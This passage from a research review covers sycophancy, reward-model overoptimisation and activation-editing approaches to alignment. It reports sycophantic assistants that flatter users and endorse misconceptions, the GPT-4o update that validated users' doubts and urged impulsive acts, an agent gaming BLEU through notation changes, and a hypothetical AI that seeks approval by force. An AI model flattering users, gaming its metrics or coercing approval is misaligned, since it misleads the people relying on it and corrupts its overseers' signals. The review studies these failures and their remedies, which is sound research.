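Methods without a reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted methods such as DPO when GPT-4's preferences replaced the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline. The BiPO steering vectors described earlier are trained with a loss of the same form as DPO's, so they could follow a similar curve as training continues or the vector's strength increases.

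All of these experiments used a language model to define what counted as a good answer. They show that a model can drift away from its raters' standard, but not whether that standard was right. If the gold model had scored flattery highly, a reward model that learned to do the same would have counted as accurate.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

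To test whether human preferences reward this behaviour, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 properties, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model used these comparisons to predict which answer the crowdworkers had preferred. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the most predictive properties. However, no single property changed the probability of a preference by more than about six percentage points, and the crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers.

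In another test, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored replies to a user who stated one of 266 common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic reply, which agreed with the user, above a plain correction 95% of the time. This figure exaggerates the problem because the sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts, while the plain correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

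Crowdworkers were also less reliable on harder misconceptions. They did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, so the sycophantic replies must have persuaded them more than flattered them. Giving mentors time and sources to check answers might therefore help as much as finding mentors who dislike flattery.

Sharma and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling with the reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured, but some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had contributed too.

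Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests of sycophancy on each of three open models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, using versions saved after each stage of training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, but the average change across all nine was only about 0.3 points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models had trained on examples of good answers.

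These results make it unlikely that preference training is always the main cause. Human judgement could still play a part, since the worked examples may reflect the preferences of the people or earlier assistants that wrote them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that agreement is often the right response, as when the user's claim is true. In the preference datasets they studied, the clearest rewards for agreement often appeared in those cases. A model could still learn the simpler rule that agreement earns approval, and apply it to false claims.

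### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI, user ratings probably made ChatGPT more sycophantic. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

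The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the users' ratings probably amplified the shift because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company calls this an early assessment and doesn't report how much each change contributed, so the effect of the ratings alone can't be determined from this case.

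The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

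The model passed the trial, which tested it on new raters. But these users came from the same public whose ratings had shaped the update, so a shared liking for agreeable answers helped the model in both the ratings and the trial. The trial was also short, and an answer that feels supportive today may look worse to the same user a month after they have acted on it. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

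Memory may add another problem that ratings of single answers miss. OpenAI saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. A mentor who approves an edited model's answers to anonymous questions has therefore not tested how the model answers when it has information about the user.

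### A constant shift in the activations

Overfitting during training can leave a trace that resembles activation biasing. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models trained on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five positions. These averages revealed what the model had been trained on, since 20% to 80% of the 20 words most strongly associated with them related to that subject. Adding a multiple of the difference to the model's activations made it write like its training data, even in reply to an unrelated request.

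The researchers suspect the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can reduce its errors by making words about cakes more likely, whatever the prompt. To test this, they replaced the part of the trained model's activations along the shift with the corresponding part from the original model. For example, if the original activations are (1, 2), the trained model's are (4, 3), and the shift points along the first number, the edited activations are (1, 3). The edit made all three models they tested worse on their training data and made two of them better at predicting unrelated text. The result for the third was unclear.

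Mixing ordinary text into the training data greatly reduced the shift, even with only one ordinary document for every ten on the narrow subject, but the models also learned the intended facts less well, especially one of the Llama models. Training on fewer examples had the same two effects. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes a direction while the model learns, was of limited help.

No human raters took part in this study, so it gives only indirect evidence about mentors. It suggests that approved answers that all share a tone could teach a model to use that tone everywhere. The broad training that turns a language model into an assistant left little or no readable shift in activations, presumably because its examples have much less in common. A developer who trains a model on one mentor's favourite answers could compare activations on unrelated text before and after training to see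 whether the mentor's style has spread to it.

A model can also satisfy its raters while keeping an unwanted tendency. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after it was trained as an assistant, using 84 prompts on politics and other subjects. After training, the model's political answers were balanced, and its scores along a direction that separates Republican from Democratic language covered less than a quarter of their former range. The direction remained, though, and strengthening it could still produce partisan text. Tam attributes the change to RLHF, but the assistant had also learned to follow instructions, which could account for part of it. Raters who saw only the balanced answers could not have known that the partisan direction was still there.

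### Whether a small edit overfits less

Training can adjust billions of weights to suit the raters, whereas an edit changes only a few units. A mentor who chooses between strengthening and weakening one unit therefore can't accidentally encode many small quirks in the model. By the earlier bound, about 220 judgements of each option would be enough to compare the two reliably. An edit also stays the same unless somebody changes it, while reinforcement learning keeps changing the model to raise the reward.

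The conceptual essay *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* makes a version of this argument about a hypothetical future AI system that learns by reinforcement. The longer such a system learns, the more closely its desires match its reward, including the reward's mistakes. If human approval is part of the reward, for example, the system may learn to obtain approval by force. One possible solution is to find a concept such as human flourishing inside the system, turn it directly into a strong desire, and then limit further changes. According to the essay, this replaces one problem with another, because nobody knows how the system will apply the concept in situations its developers did not foresee.

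The argument for small edits holds for noise in the ratings, but not for the mentors' own preferences. Suppose an edit can make answers either longer or shorter. If 70% of the mentors prefer long answers and 70% of the users prefer short ones, a thousand votes from the mentors will almost certainly select the wrong edit for the users, even though there are only two options. Even with ProFS, which tolerates wrong labels, someone has to choose what to remove.

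Gao and colleagues note that small, well-aimed changes could alter a model's behaviour substantially while keeping the KL divergence low. Limited edits can also exploit a score. For example, Koltcov and colleagues' agent raised BLEU by changing the notation, and a mentor who likes neat notation could reward the same edit.

None of the unit-editing experiments described so far tested this directly. A direct test would have mentors choose edits on a matter of taste, then compare their ratings of the edited model with ratings from people who did not choose the edits. *GAN Dissection* came closest, because crowdworkers judged images after Bau and colleagues had chosen which units to silence. But most people agree about what makes an image look unrealistic, and the study did not measure whether the researchers liked the results more than the crowdworkers did.

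Evidence from training can fill only part of this gap. The findings on sycophancy should apply to any edit chosen by rating outputs, because they concern what people approve of, however developers use that approval. They apply less to mentors who inspect units, because inspecting units doesn't expose them to flattery, but these mentors may still share mistaken beliefs about what should count. The small loss on InstructGPT's held-out labellers is a reasonable guess for mentors with similar backgrounds and instructions. The threshold of 2,000 comparisons and the particular shape of the over-optimisation curve probably don't carry over, because both come from training models with many more adjustable numbers.

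### Reducing dependence on the raters

Geva and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for using more people. In their study, adding a few training examples from a new writer raised accuracy on that writer's other questions by 10 to 20 points. They recommend that different people supply the training and test data. For unit edits, a developer could copy Ouyang and colleagues' design by dividing the mentors into five groups, choosing an edit from four groups' judgements and asking the fifth to rate the result. Repeating this with each group as the rater would show how much approval depends on who chose the edit. The earlier variance formula is also a reason to add mentors rather than collect more ratings from each.

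Recruiting a wider range of mentors may also reduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend it because Community Alignment showed the weakest preference for agreeable answers, but that dataset also differed from the others in its questions and instructions. The wording of the question may matter as much as who answers it. When Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers before each conversation, the same reward model selected less sycophantic replies.

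Stopping early can prevent over-optimisation, provided the developer knows when to stop. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour worked much like stopping early. It limited how far the model moved but did not give a better gold score at the same distance. Developers cannot use the reward model's score to decide when to stop, because it keeps rising after the gold score peaks. A developer increasing the strength of an offset should therefore collect new ratings from held-out raters at each step and stop when their approval begins to fall.

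None of these measures will detect a preference that the mentors and held-out raters share. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and give more weight to expert testers, even when users' ratings look good. For factual questions, checking whether the model's answers are correct is more direct.

Replacing the raters with a language model doesn't avoid the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with automated judges whose instructions emphasised or played down values they had selected as likely to favour sycophancy, such as empathy and social harmony. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points compared with playing them down. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions, so a developer who uses an automated judge has to test its instructions as well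 as the edited model.
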